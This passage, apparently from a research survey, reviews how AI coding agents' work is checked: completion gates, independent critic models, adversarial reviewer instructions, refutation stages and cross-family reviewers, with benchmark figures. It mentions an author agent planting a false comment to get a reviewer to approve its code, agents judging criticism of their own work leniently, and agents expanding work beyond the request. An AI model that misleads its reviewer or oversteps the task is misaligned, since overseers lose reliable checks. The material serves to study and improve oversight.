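| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 | −3.2 |
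| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 for false rejections | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 for false rejections | +2.7 |
| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 | +13.2 to +23.8 |

Instructions and reminders are easy to add, and agents rarely checked their work without them. On Terminal-Bench, unprompted agents ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited files. When reminded after each edit, they ran something within two turns more than 90% of the time, but it wasn't always the right check. One agent, asked to speed up a slow database query, confirmed after its reminders that the new query gave exactly the same output as the old one, but the new query took 0.82 seconds and the limit was about 0.64.

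At the completion gates, telling the agent it had failed worked better than asking it to inspect its changes. An agent typically took 4 to 6 more steps after a request to inspect, but 12 to 19 after a rejection. The cost is high because the main agent does all the extra work with its long, expensive context. The best gate rejected the work and also stepped in early if the agent was still working after 80% of the time had passed.

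The critic was a cheaper source of improvement, partly because of its low price. Every coding model had the same critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs about a fifth as much per token as the most expensive coding models in the test. It does cost more per token than one of the coding models it checked, DeepSeek V4-Flash.

The evidence for the critic is strongest on Terminal-Bench, where the best design improved all seven models. On SWE-bench, much of the average gain comes from Kimi-K2.7-Code, which improved by 14 to 21 points with a critic. Without that model, the critics' average gains fall to between 1.9 and 4.8 points, below the best completion gate's 6.7. The VisualBench results also depend heavily on one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored between +71 and +92 with a critic. Leaving it out cuts the range for independent review to between +3.6 and +12.7, which is still better than self-checking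 but smaller than the headline figures.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of a fresh context. The critic was a separate model and could run its own tests. It also had much longer instructions than the self-checking agents and had to list every requirement and record evidence for each. Zhang and colleagues did not test the coding models as their own critics in a fresh context, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the gain.

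### Changes alone or the whole trajectory

Comparisons among the four critic designs are more informative about context, because all four used the same model. Every critic saw the task and the changes and could use the running environment, and two also saw the trajectory. The critics were instructed either to work from the requirements alone (*task-first*) or to test the agent's claims and assumptions as well (*claim-guided*).

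| Instructions | What the critic saw | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-guided | Changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task-first | Changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Claim-guided | Changes and trajectory | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Task-first | Changes and trajectory | +9.5 | +3.9 |

Seeing the author's reasoning helped critics in some tests and hurt them in others, so it doesn't seem to harm a reviewer's judgement in general. On Terminal-Bench, critics with the trajectory scored 2.5 or 2.6 points higher than those without it. On SWE-bench, the trajectory raised the claim-guided critic's score by a point and lowered the task-first critic's by 2.7. On VisualBench, where all the critics had claim-guided instructions, those with only the changes scored +21.2 and those with the trajectory scored +13.2. When the critics also had to look at the finished product on screen, the gap narrowed, with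 scores of +23.8 and +21.6 respectively.

Task-first instructions produced the larger gain in three of the four coding comparisons, but one of those results reverses if final accuracy is compared instead. On Terminal-Bench, the claim-guided critic that saw only the changes had a baseline of 56.8% instead of 55.1%, and it finished at 62.7%, slightly above the 62.0% of its task-first counterpart. The different baseline also affects the evidence for showing the reviewer the trajectory. The claim-guided critic that saw the trajectory finished at 63.5%, less than a point above the one that saw only the changes.

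Most of these differences are too small to rely on. With about 30 tasks and three attempts at each, a single run changes one model's score by about a point. A rough calculation that treats all runs as independent suggests that chance alone could easily produce a gap of two or three points between two averages over seven models.

The instructions also limit what we can conclude about anchoring from these results. Every version included an instruction to be sceptical, and the versions with a trajectory also included a warning not to trust the agent's reasoning or claims. A reviewer without such a warning might be easier to mislead. The trajectory also raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% on the coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default, which seems reasonable given the trajectory's added cost and inconsistent benefit.

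Luo and colleagues looked more closely at how a reviewer uses a trajectory. They collected 339 pieces of code that agents had written for 113 programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, compared each piece with a reference solution and wrote a total of 882 comments on what was wrong. The same model then reviewed the code without seeing the reference solution or these comments. Recall here is the percentage of the 882 comments that the review also made, averaged over six combinations of coding model and review software. Cost is the range of median costs per review.

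| What the reviewer had besides the code | Recall | Recall on comments that explain a failed task | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0 | 22.9 | 0.36–0.56 |
| Full trajectory | 25.9 | – | – |
| Messages between user and agent, without commands or output | 29.0 | 30.8 | 0.45–0.60 |
| Trajectory, from which the reviewer first selected useful evidence | 27.8 | 31.7 | 0.60–0.91 |
| Trajectory, but only after a first look at the code | 27.1 | 32.5 | 0.71–1.06 |
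| Trajectory, which the reviewer first turned into a list of questions to test | 30.4 | 40.4 | 1.13–2.06 |

Simply making the full trajectory available added less than three points, and it helped in only four of the six combinations. The other two declined by one and two comments, which is too small a change to show harm. The reviewers opened only about 10% of the trajectory text, which may explain the small gain. Every method that organised the material did better. Reviewers given the messages alone found more than those given the full record, and their reviews cost little more than reviews without the messages.

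Turning the trajectory into questions worked best, especially for faults that explained why the code failed its task. There were only 51 such comments, however. In one case, an agent added a setting to FastAPI, a Python framework for web services. The setting could be on, off or unspecified. If it was unspecified, a setting further out in the program was supposed to apply. The trajectory showed that a test of which setting takes precedence failed, then passed after a repair. The reviewer asked whether the repair also worked when one group of web addresses sat inside another. It didn't, because the code turned "unspecified" into "off" when it copied the inner group.

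However, the comparison has a serious problem because the reviewers who saw only the code did not receive the task description, whereas the trajectory and the messages both included it. GPT-5.6 Sol had also used the description to write the reference comments. Some of the gain, and possibly most of it, may therefore come from knowing the task. Zhang and colleagues gave all their critics the task, so their results better show what the trajectory adds beyond the task description.

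Luo and colleagues also did not measure precision, because a comment missing from their list might still be right. The reviewers with the messages at least did not raise their recall by commenting more. They made 1,890 comments, compared with 1,945 from the reviewers with only the code. No set of material was enough to find every fault. In every combination, the reviewers with only the code found some faults that reviewers using even the most successful method missed.

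### More rounds and more critics

A harness can run more reviews instead of giving one reviewer more context. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench with critics that saw the changes and had claim-guided instructions. In repeated rounds, the agent revised its work after each objection and the critic reviewed it again. With several critics, each reviewed the same version in its own context, without seeing the others' findings. The agent then revised the work once, using all the objections.

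| Setting | Tasks solved (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7 | $0.47 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6 | $0.61 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4 | $0.60 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1 | $0.77 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8 | $0.62 |

Four critics did almost as well as four rounds and cost about a fifth less. The critics themselves cost about 14 cents in both settings, but repeated rounds cost more overall because the main agent has to start work again after every objection. The second round raised accuracy by 2.9 points, and the next two together added only half a point.

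The averages combine very different results for different models. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. In each further round, the agent can break something that worked.

Repeated rounds also reduce the critic's independence somewhat. From the second round on, the critic received its previous checklist and feedback, so it lacked what Song calls temporal independence. To limit the effect, the critic was told to draw up a new list of requirements before consulting the old one. Separate critics avoid the problem, but they make false alarms more likely, because a single objection sends the work back. If each of four critics independently had a 10% chance of objecting to sound work, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Critics that run the same model would probably agree more often than independent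 ones, which would reduce both the false alarms and the benefit of having four.

### Passing on what the user said

For the parcel collections, the reviewer needs the user's remark but not the rest of the session. Adding more critics would not help, because every critic without that remark could raise the same wrong objection.

The simplest solution is for the harness to treat all the user's messages as part of the task and copy them to the reviewer word for word. The reviewer then sees any constraints the user set without the author agent's explanations. The harness should not rely on the agent to summarise the conversation, because a summary is another of the agent's claims. Luo and colleagues got good results in their experiment when reviewers saw messages, which is consistent with this approach, but those reviewers saw the agent's messages as well as the user's. None of these studies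 tested the user's messages alone.

Cognition deals with the problem after the review. Its reviewer works without the conversation, and the coding agent then uses the user's instructions to decide which findings to act on. Yan says this step is essential to prevent endless loops, work outside the request and changes that go against the user's wishes. In the parcel example, the agent would recognise the objection to the missing repeats and dismiss it. This keeps the reviewer's view fresh, but it lets the coding agent judge complaints about its own work, which agents tend to do leniently. A harness could reduce the risk by requiring the agent to quote any user instruction it relies on to dismiss a finding.

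Current experiments can't settle which approach is better. Telling a reviewer about such constraints should mainly reduce false alarms, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report a false alarm rate. Until someone measures it, the user's messages are the safest addition to the task and the changes, because they are usually short and define what counts as correct.

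## Telling the reviewer to find faults

Myers advised testers to start by assuming that the errors are there, and developers now give language models much the same advice. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, recommends an "adversarial review step" before anyone treats a task as done. The guide also warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

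Telling a reviewer to find faults could help it notice more of them, or could just make it flag more things as faults. Either would raise the number of real faults it reports, so that number alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

### What an adversarial instruction contains

Adversarial framing usually has some mix of four parts:

- A presumption of error: the reviewer starts by assuming that the work contains a fault.
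- A burden of proof: the instructions settle who needs evidence. Either the reviewer treats every doubtful point as a fault until something clears it, or it has to support each fault it reports.
- A list of attacks: specific ways to break the work, such as an empty input, two users acting at once or a server that doesn't answer.
- A default verdict: what the reviewer decides when it can neither confirm a fault nor rule it out.

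One example is the agent that tried to lift a limit on search results by changing a service's default. An adversarial instruction to its reviewer might be to assume that users still get only 100 results, trace one search from the page to the service, and reject the edit unless more than 100 results come back. In a balanced review, the reviewer would ask whether the edit meets the request and what is good and bad about it.

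The parts of a fault-finding instruction probably have different effects. A list of attacks shows the reviewer where to look, which could reveal faults without adding false alarms. Yang and colleagues saw roughly this effect when they gave a model a catalogue of typical false claims. Both its recall and its precision rose. Telling the reviewer to presume error or to reject by default gives it no information about the work. These instructions mostly lower the amount of doubt the reviewer needs before reporting a fault, while requiring evidence for each fault raises it.

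"Adversarial" has two other common meanings in research on language models. It can describe a debate, in which several models argue and a judge or a vote settles the answer, whereas an adversarial reviewer needs no opponent. It can also describe an attack, in which somebody designs an input to make a model misbehave. For example, an author agent could plant a persuasive false comment to get the reviewer to approve its code.

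### Better detection or more complaints

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s for problems such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. Applied to review, the theory treats each change as looking suspicious to some degree. Faulty changes look more suspicious than sound ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags every change above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more faulty changes but also flags more sound ones. A reviewer gets better at telling the two groups apart only if the difference in how suspicious they look grows relative to the spread within each group.

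The distance between the groups is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate, the share of faulty changes that the reviewer flags, and F is the false alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer that guesses has a d′ of 0. The position of the cutoff is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

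When c is 0, the reviewer misses faulty changes at the same rate as it flags sound ones. The reviewer is lenient when c is positive and strict when c is negative.

The reviewer in the earlier example flagged 60% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. Suppose telling it to find faults raises these rates to 80% and 30%.

| Instructions | Faulty changes flagged (of 20) | Sound changes flagged (of 80) | Precision | d′ | c |
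|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 8 | 60% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial | 16 | 24 | 40% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

The adversarial instructions produce 20 extra flags, but only four of them are on faulty changes. The adversarial reviewer is slightly worse than the original at telling faulty changes from sound ones. If the original reviewer had lowered its cutoff until it caught 80% of the faulty changes, it would have flagged about 20 sound ones, compared with the adversarial reviewer's 24.

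The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, which may not be true of real reviewers. When a rate is near 0% or 100%, a few cases can also change d′ a lot.

### How strict reviewers are to begin with

An instruction to be stricter helps a lenient reviewer more than it helps one that already rejects too much. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) measured the strictness of 12 models on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Both modules in a pair were meant to meet the same specification, and simulation had confirmed that only one did. Most of the faulty modules were real failures by code-writing models. The reviewer saw one module at a time, could not run it, and had to call it correct or buggy.

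Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Altogether, the models rejected sound modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. The table gives d′ and c for five of the models.

| Reviewer | Faulty modules flagged (%) | Sound modules flagged (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
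| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5 | 28.9 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 58.8 | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7 | 41.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

GPT-4.1 catches slightly more faults than Claude Haiku 5.5, so it would rank higher by recall, but it also rejects more than half of the sound modules. Its low d′ means that it is worse at telling faulty modules from sound ones, as well as stricter. Recall hides this weakness because a stricter reviewer catches more faults by rejecting more modules overall. Telling GPT-4.1 to assume that the work is wrong could help it catch at most two more faulty modules, but could also make it reject up to 47 more sound ones.

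The high hit rates also include some faulty modules that were flagged for the wrong reason. Mahmud checked the explanations behind 1,309 correct detections and found that 94% named the real defect. Llama 3.3 called 74% of the faulty modules buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them. One module had a broken reset, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected it for using a legal construct, and neither mentioned the reset.

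Mahmud's instructions leaned slightly toward finding faults. They told reviewers not to assume that code works because its syntax is valid, but didn't also warn them against false alarms. Mahmud didn't test the models without the syntax warning, so its effect is unknown.

Other judges are lenient. Jain and colleagues, cited in Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), found judges that approved 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. That gives a c of about 1.2, as lenient as GPT-4.1 was strict. Adversarial instructions might well improve such a judge. Recommending them or advising against them is of little use without first measuring the reviewer's false alarm rate.

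### What happens when the instructions change

A direct test of adversarial framing would give one reviewer the same artifacts twice, once with adversarial instructions and once with balanced ones, and compare both rates. No such test has turned up, and the available experiments vary a closely related factor instead.

The nearest comparison comes from Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They took more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked five models whether the code met the requirement. In one version of the instructions, the models had to answer only yes or no. In another, they also had to give a short explanation. In the longest, they had to give a verdict and, if it was no, explain it and repair the code. None of the versions told the model to presume an error, but the longest leans towards fault-finding because two of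 its three steps apply only to code that the model has rejected.

The table compares the shortest and longest versions on MBPP, the largest of the three task sets. GPT-4o has no d′ for the longest version because it missed almost nothing, and the formula doesn't work when misses are that rare.

| Model | Faulty code flagged (%), verdict only | Faulty code flagged (%), with explanation and repair | Sound code flagged (%), verdict only | Sound code flagged (%), with explanation and repair | d′, verdict only | d′, with explanation and repair |
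|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.4 | 94.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7 | 92.3 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 1.66 | 1.69 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 94.8 | 95.7 | 60.9 | 74.3 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 98.1 | 74.7 | 88.2 | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | about 100 | 35.9 | 87.9 | 2.15 | – |

The longer instructions made Claude and Gemini somewhat stricter but no better at telling sound code from faulty code (their d′ barely changed). The two small open models became much stricter, and their d′ fell, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT-4o changed the most. The longer instructions removed nearly all of its 19 misses but added 267 false alarms.

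Longer instructions don't always have this effect. Asking Mistral for an explanation but no repair lowered its false alarm rate on MBPP from 60.9% to 47.8% and its hit rate by about two points. The models tested were older and judged small functions without running them, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current reviewers with tools.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a 2025 paper on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues gave models guidelines that ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Higher recall came with lower precision. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz said that GPT-5, when told to report every possible issue, reports many, with high recall and much lower precision. Asking a reviewer to report more is different from telling it to presume an error, but both would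 probably lower its cutoff for reporting a problem.

Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole repository and could run code. Changing the cutoff could not have done both. This fits the view that, in an adversarial instruction, material to examine and places to look can improve detection, while pressure to object mostly moves the cutoff.

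One change of wording, unrelated to hostility, did improve accuracy in Mahmud's experiment. The standard instructions asked for a verdict and then a reason. When Mahmud instead told the models to trace the logic before deciding, accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points for three models that normally gave short answers, mostly because they rejected fewer sound modules. GPT-4.1 went from 70% to 86%.

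Mahmud then tested the two changes separately on those three models. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Keeping the verdict first but telling the model to trace the logic lowered accuracy by about a point, although the answers became three times as long. Once a model had written its verdict, its later reasoning rarely changed it. For example, Google's Gemma 4 labeled one module correct and then wrote that the module computed the wrong logical operation and was buggy.

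This may help explain why more detailed instructions helped Jin and Chen's reviewers so little. The longest version required the verdict first, so any careful thought it encouraged came too late to affect that verdict.

### How many false alarms are worth accepting

A lower cutoff can be the right choice even if detection doesn't improve, when missed faults are expensive and false alarms are cheap. Trębacz and colleagues write the expected value of showing a finding to a developer as

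P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm).

C(saved) is what the developer saves by catching the fault now, C(verification) is what it takes to look into the finding, and C(false alarm) is the further damage from a wrong finding.

Suppose checking a flag takes half an hour and a false one wastes another hour. The adversarial instructions in the earlier example produced 20 extra flags, of which four were right. Checking them takes 10 hours, and the 16 false ones waste 16 more. Catching the four real faults has to save more than 26 hours in total, an average of 6.5 hours each, before the stricter reviewer is worth having. Catching a fault that leaks customers' data would easily save that much, unlike catching a misleading label in an internal tool.

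This sum leaves out what happens when people stop reading. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers bypass a noisy reviewer, which then catches nothing. Agarwal gives an example from security. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision. By October 2025, its reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Inside the company, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they only loosely indicate precision because a developer can act on a wrong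 comment or ignore a right one.

The company makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. Nobody has to read an automated check's false alarms during training, so the check can be oversensitive, and Trębacz and colleagues prioritize catching as many mistakes as possible. They advise against using the same checker for both jobs.

False alarms still do harm when a harness passes findings straight to the author agent and the agent acts on them, even though this setup might seem closer to the training case because no person reads the findings. Anthropic's guide warns that acting on every finding leads to extra layers of code, defensive checks and tests for situations that can't occur. It advises telling the reviewer to flag only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements, which partly offsets the pressure from the adversarial instruction.

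### Trying to refute each finding

A harness can also let the reviewer report faults freely and then check them in a second stage. That stage tries to refute each finding separately, and the harness keeps only the findings that were not refuted.

In the example, the adversarial reviewer flagged 16 faulty changes and 24 sound ones. If the second stage keeps 90% of the true findings and 20% of the false ones, an average of 14.4 true findings and 4.8 false ones remain. Precision rises from 40% to 75%, and the false alarm rate falls from 30% to 6%. The two stages together find more faults than the original reviewer, which found 12 and raised 8 false alarms, and they raise fewer false alarms. Their combined d′ is about 2.1, well above that of either set of instructions alone.

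All of this depends on how well the second stage tells true findings from false ones. If it kept 60% of the false findings, 14.4 would remain, and d′ would be 1.50, slightly below the original reviewer's. It may do better, because checking one specific claim is usually easier than searching a whole change for faults. But the second reviewer may also repeat the first one's mistake. Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts each per module, and each model's five verdicts were identical for 93% to 94% of the modules, so taking the majority didn't help. The second stage has to do something other than ask the same question again.

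Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that reviewers gave for rejecting sound code. Nearly half (48%) claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would expose it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13% on a supposed mistake at a boundary, and 12% on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style and speed were rare. The second stage can test most of the explanations by requiring the sentence that states the requirement, or an input on which the code fails.

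Some rejections that look like false alarms are correct. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) includes a manual analysis of eight models' mistakes. Misunderstood code accounted for 19% of the rejections counted as wrong, but in a few cases the program was faulty and had passed because the tests were unreliable.

#### People as the second stage

An early version of this arrangement used people to filter the findings. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, then rated critiques of it, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on the ratings. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

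McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug but also more likely to include invented bugs. To control this trade-off, they generated 28 candidate critiques by repeatedly forcing the model to quote another passage and comment on it. They then scored each critique by its predicted quality plus a bonus for each quoted passage, and chose the one with the highest score. Raising the bonus produced longer critiques that caught more bugs and invented more, much as lowering the cutoff for reporting a bug would.

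When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, which no setting of the bonus matched. They still reported more invented problems than people who worked without the critic. The code snippets were short and the models are now old, but this is direct evidence that a second stage of review can improve on the first.

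#### Models told to refute

Agarwal replaced the people with models told to kill findings. Over 31 days, agents searched for defects in security libraries and other widely used software. Each candidate then went through several stages:

1. One agent argued that the defect was real and two tried to refute it. The refuters saw only the claim, without the first agent's reasoning.
2. Two agents argued for the surviving candidates and three against, with different amounts of background.
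3. Agents tried to demonstrate the defect by running code, and others challenged its severity rating.
4. A model from another developer reviewed what was left.

The process dropped about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, or 79%. The first stage removed about 63% of them, and the second removed about 42% of the rest. On the two projects where Agarwal applied the final procedure from the start, it dropped 25 of 30. The campaign's results included four vulnerabilities with official identifiers.

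These figures don't show how accurate the refuters were. A process that discarded candidates at random could also drop 79%, and nobody knows how many of the 135 were real, though at least one was. The refuters unanimously rejected an overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, told to look for a way to make the defect matter, triggered it with 4.8 kilobytes, and the defect received an official identifier. Agarwal ran the campaign alone, changed the procedure along the way and never tested it with any of its parts removed.

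Telling reviewers to refute a finding also fails when everyone shares the same false premise. In an earlier search of OpenSSL, an encryption library, more than 80 agents came to accept a serious flaw that did not exist. It would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software responded to altered copies. Ten dedicated reviewers, some of them told to refute it, unanimously confirmed it. Another session then compiled the library and ran three test cases. The two with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing. Agarwal then required a practical test.

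#### Demanding a failing test

Jin and Chen tried to get such evidence with little extra work. When a reviewer rejected a program, it also had to supply a repaired version, and their filter ran both. If the original passed the tests and the repair behaved the same or failed, the filter overturned the rejection. If the original failed and the repair passed, the rejection stood.

The average false alarm rate across five models fell from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, another set of small tasks. Misses rose slightly in most cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MBPP, d′ rose from 1.3 to 2.2, a far larger improvement than any change of instructions produced in the same study.

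The comparison favors the filter because the filter ran the benchmark's own tests, which also help define what counts as correct. A harness that reviews new work seldom has tests that good, and if it did, it could run them without a reviewer. A test written for a particular review can also be wrong. In one of Agarwal's projects, a program written to demonstrate that a library leaked secret data had detected its own calculation rather than anything the library did.

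Claude Code comes with a code-review skill, a reusable set of instructions that has a fresh helper session look for bugs in the current changes and return its findings to the main session. A separate workflow can have a fresh model try to refute a result before the agent relies on it. Anthropic's guide gives no hit rate or false alarm rate for either.

### Adversarial Review

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, built the challenge to the findings into a conversation between two agents. Despite the name, their protocol doesn't tell the reviewer to assume that the work is wrong. The disagreement is between the reviewer and a critic who audits the review. It works as follows:

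1. The main agent writes the code, or a plan for it.
2. A reviewer looks for bugs, unusual inputs that the code mishandles and errors of logic, and ends with approval or a request for changes.
3. A critic in a fresh context says whether each reported fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any.
4. If they disagree, the reviewer answers and revises the review. They continue until they agree, for at most five rounds, and nobody edits the code in the meantime.
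5. If they agreed at once that there was no fault, the harness accepts the code. Otherwise, the main agent revises it and the review starts again.

Freezing the code keeps the agents from rewriting it while they still disagree about what is wrong. The critic both filters findings and adds to them, so it could make the review stricter or more lenient.

Qiu and Gill first tested the protocol on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. They compared it with simpler arrangements and with MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their verdicts.

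| Method | Reviewing agents | Problems solved (%) | Hard problems solved (of 57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 77 | 35 |
| Agent reviews its own code | 0 | 77 | 35 |
| One reviewer | 1 | 77 | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 2 | 75 | 34 |
| MARS | 4 | 82 | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 2 | 87 | 43 |

Adversarial Review's lead over MARS is uncertain, because Qiu and Gill report 85% and 43 hard problems for MARS in their text but 82% and 39 in their table. The comparison with a single reviewer is more useful, since both methods gave the reviewer identical instructions, and Adversarial Review solved about ten more problems. The critic may explain the gain, but the protocol also let the main agent revise its code repeatedly, whereas the single reviewer led to only one revision. Adversarial wording can't explain the gain, because the reviewer's instructions contained none.

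The same protocol did worst when Qiu and Gill evaluated the reviews directly. They ran it on 100 real pull requests and had another model compare its comments with those of the human reviewers. Its F1 score was 0.457, against 0.495 for one reviewer and about 0.50 for both MARS and two separate reviewers.

Two cases show what went wrong. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with some hedged worries. The critic endorsed all of them and added a speculation of its own, and the judge classed three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved faulty code and the critic raised a real objection. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the review left out the bug. The agents had to agree and did so without evidence, which Qiu and Gill call false consensus.

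To remedy this, they changed the burden of proof. The critic now had to agree, disagree by citing code that contradicted the finding, or raise a concern that it couldn't support with code. When the critic raised an unsupported concern, the reviewer had to cite code that either confirmed or refuted the finding, then keep or drop it accordingly. With the agents and the order of steps unchanged, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the five.

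That is the clearest sign in these experiments that the wording of a challenge matters. The wording that helped was a request for evidence rather than more suspicion. The size of the gain is less certain. Qiu and Gill wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same 100 pull requests they used for the final score, which tends to exaggerate an improvement. The scoring also counts a correct comment as wrong if no human reviewer made it.

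Qiu and Gill then gave the protocol to Claude Code as written instructions and ran it on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code solved 75.2% of them, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% without review. That is 18 more issues than the unreviewed agent solved, but it used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Qiu and Gill didn't test a lone reviewer for comparison here, so any fresh review might have gained as much.

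One of the extra successes involved matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Clearing a chart erased settings that hid some of its labels. Both without review and with MARS, the agent restored the settings after they were erased, and both patches failed. With Adversarial Review, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic caught it. The agent then changed how the chart was cleared to preserve the settings.

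Review made the result worse on a task in astropy, a library for astronomers. The task was to add one option to a function that writes tables. Without review, the agent did this in 24 lines that passed the tests. During Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user read a table separately. The critic didn't object that this was outside the request, so the agent added a way to read tables, removed a setting that other code relied on, and failed.

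## Reviewers from a different model family

In Adversarial Review, the critic can run the same model as the reviewer whose findings it audits. If that model has learned something false, neither agent is likely to notice. One remedy is to give the review to a model from another *family*, a line of related models from one developer, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. The argument for doing so has four steps:

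1. Every model has blind spots, errors that it makes repeatedly and doesn't notice in its own work.
2. Models from different families have different blind spots.
3. A model that wouldn't make a particular error can recognise it in another model's work.
4. A reviewer from a second family will therefore catch faults that a reviewer from the author's family misses.

Even two reviews by the same model catch somewhat different faults, because a model's output varies between sessions. A reviewer from a different family is therefore worth adding only if it catches more faults than a second session of the same model would, without raising too many false alarms.

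There is good evidence that models have blind spots. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine Qwen and Llama models trivia and science questions and sampled 15 extra answers to each question. They call an error *self-consistent* if the model repeats it in every answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers than small models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

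Asking the same model again doesn't expose these errors. One detection method treats an answer as suspect if the model's repeated answers differ in meaning. On the science questions, it separated Llama 3.1 8B's varying errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.88, but for self-consistent errors the figure was 0.46, no better than guessing.

It is harder to establish that blind spots differ between families, and the case for a cross-family reviewer depends on it.

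### Programs written by separate people

Engineers once relied on a similar assumption about people, that programmers working separately would make independent mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several programmers or teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If each version fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, two particular versions fail together once in a million.

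In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

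Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. However, two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, and in two of those tests eight programs failed. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 tests with shared failures. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them.

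About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the system's limited precision. Others forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees when they checked whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain the shared faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests remove individual slips and leave common misconceptions behind. If the second explanation is right, a reviewer is more likely to share the misconceptions that remain in an agent's work, because the agent usually compiles and tests it before handing it over.

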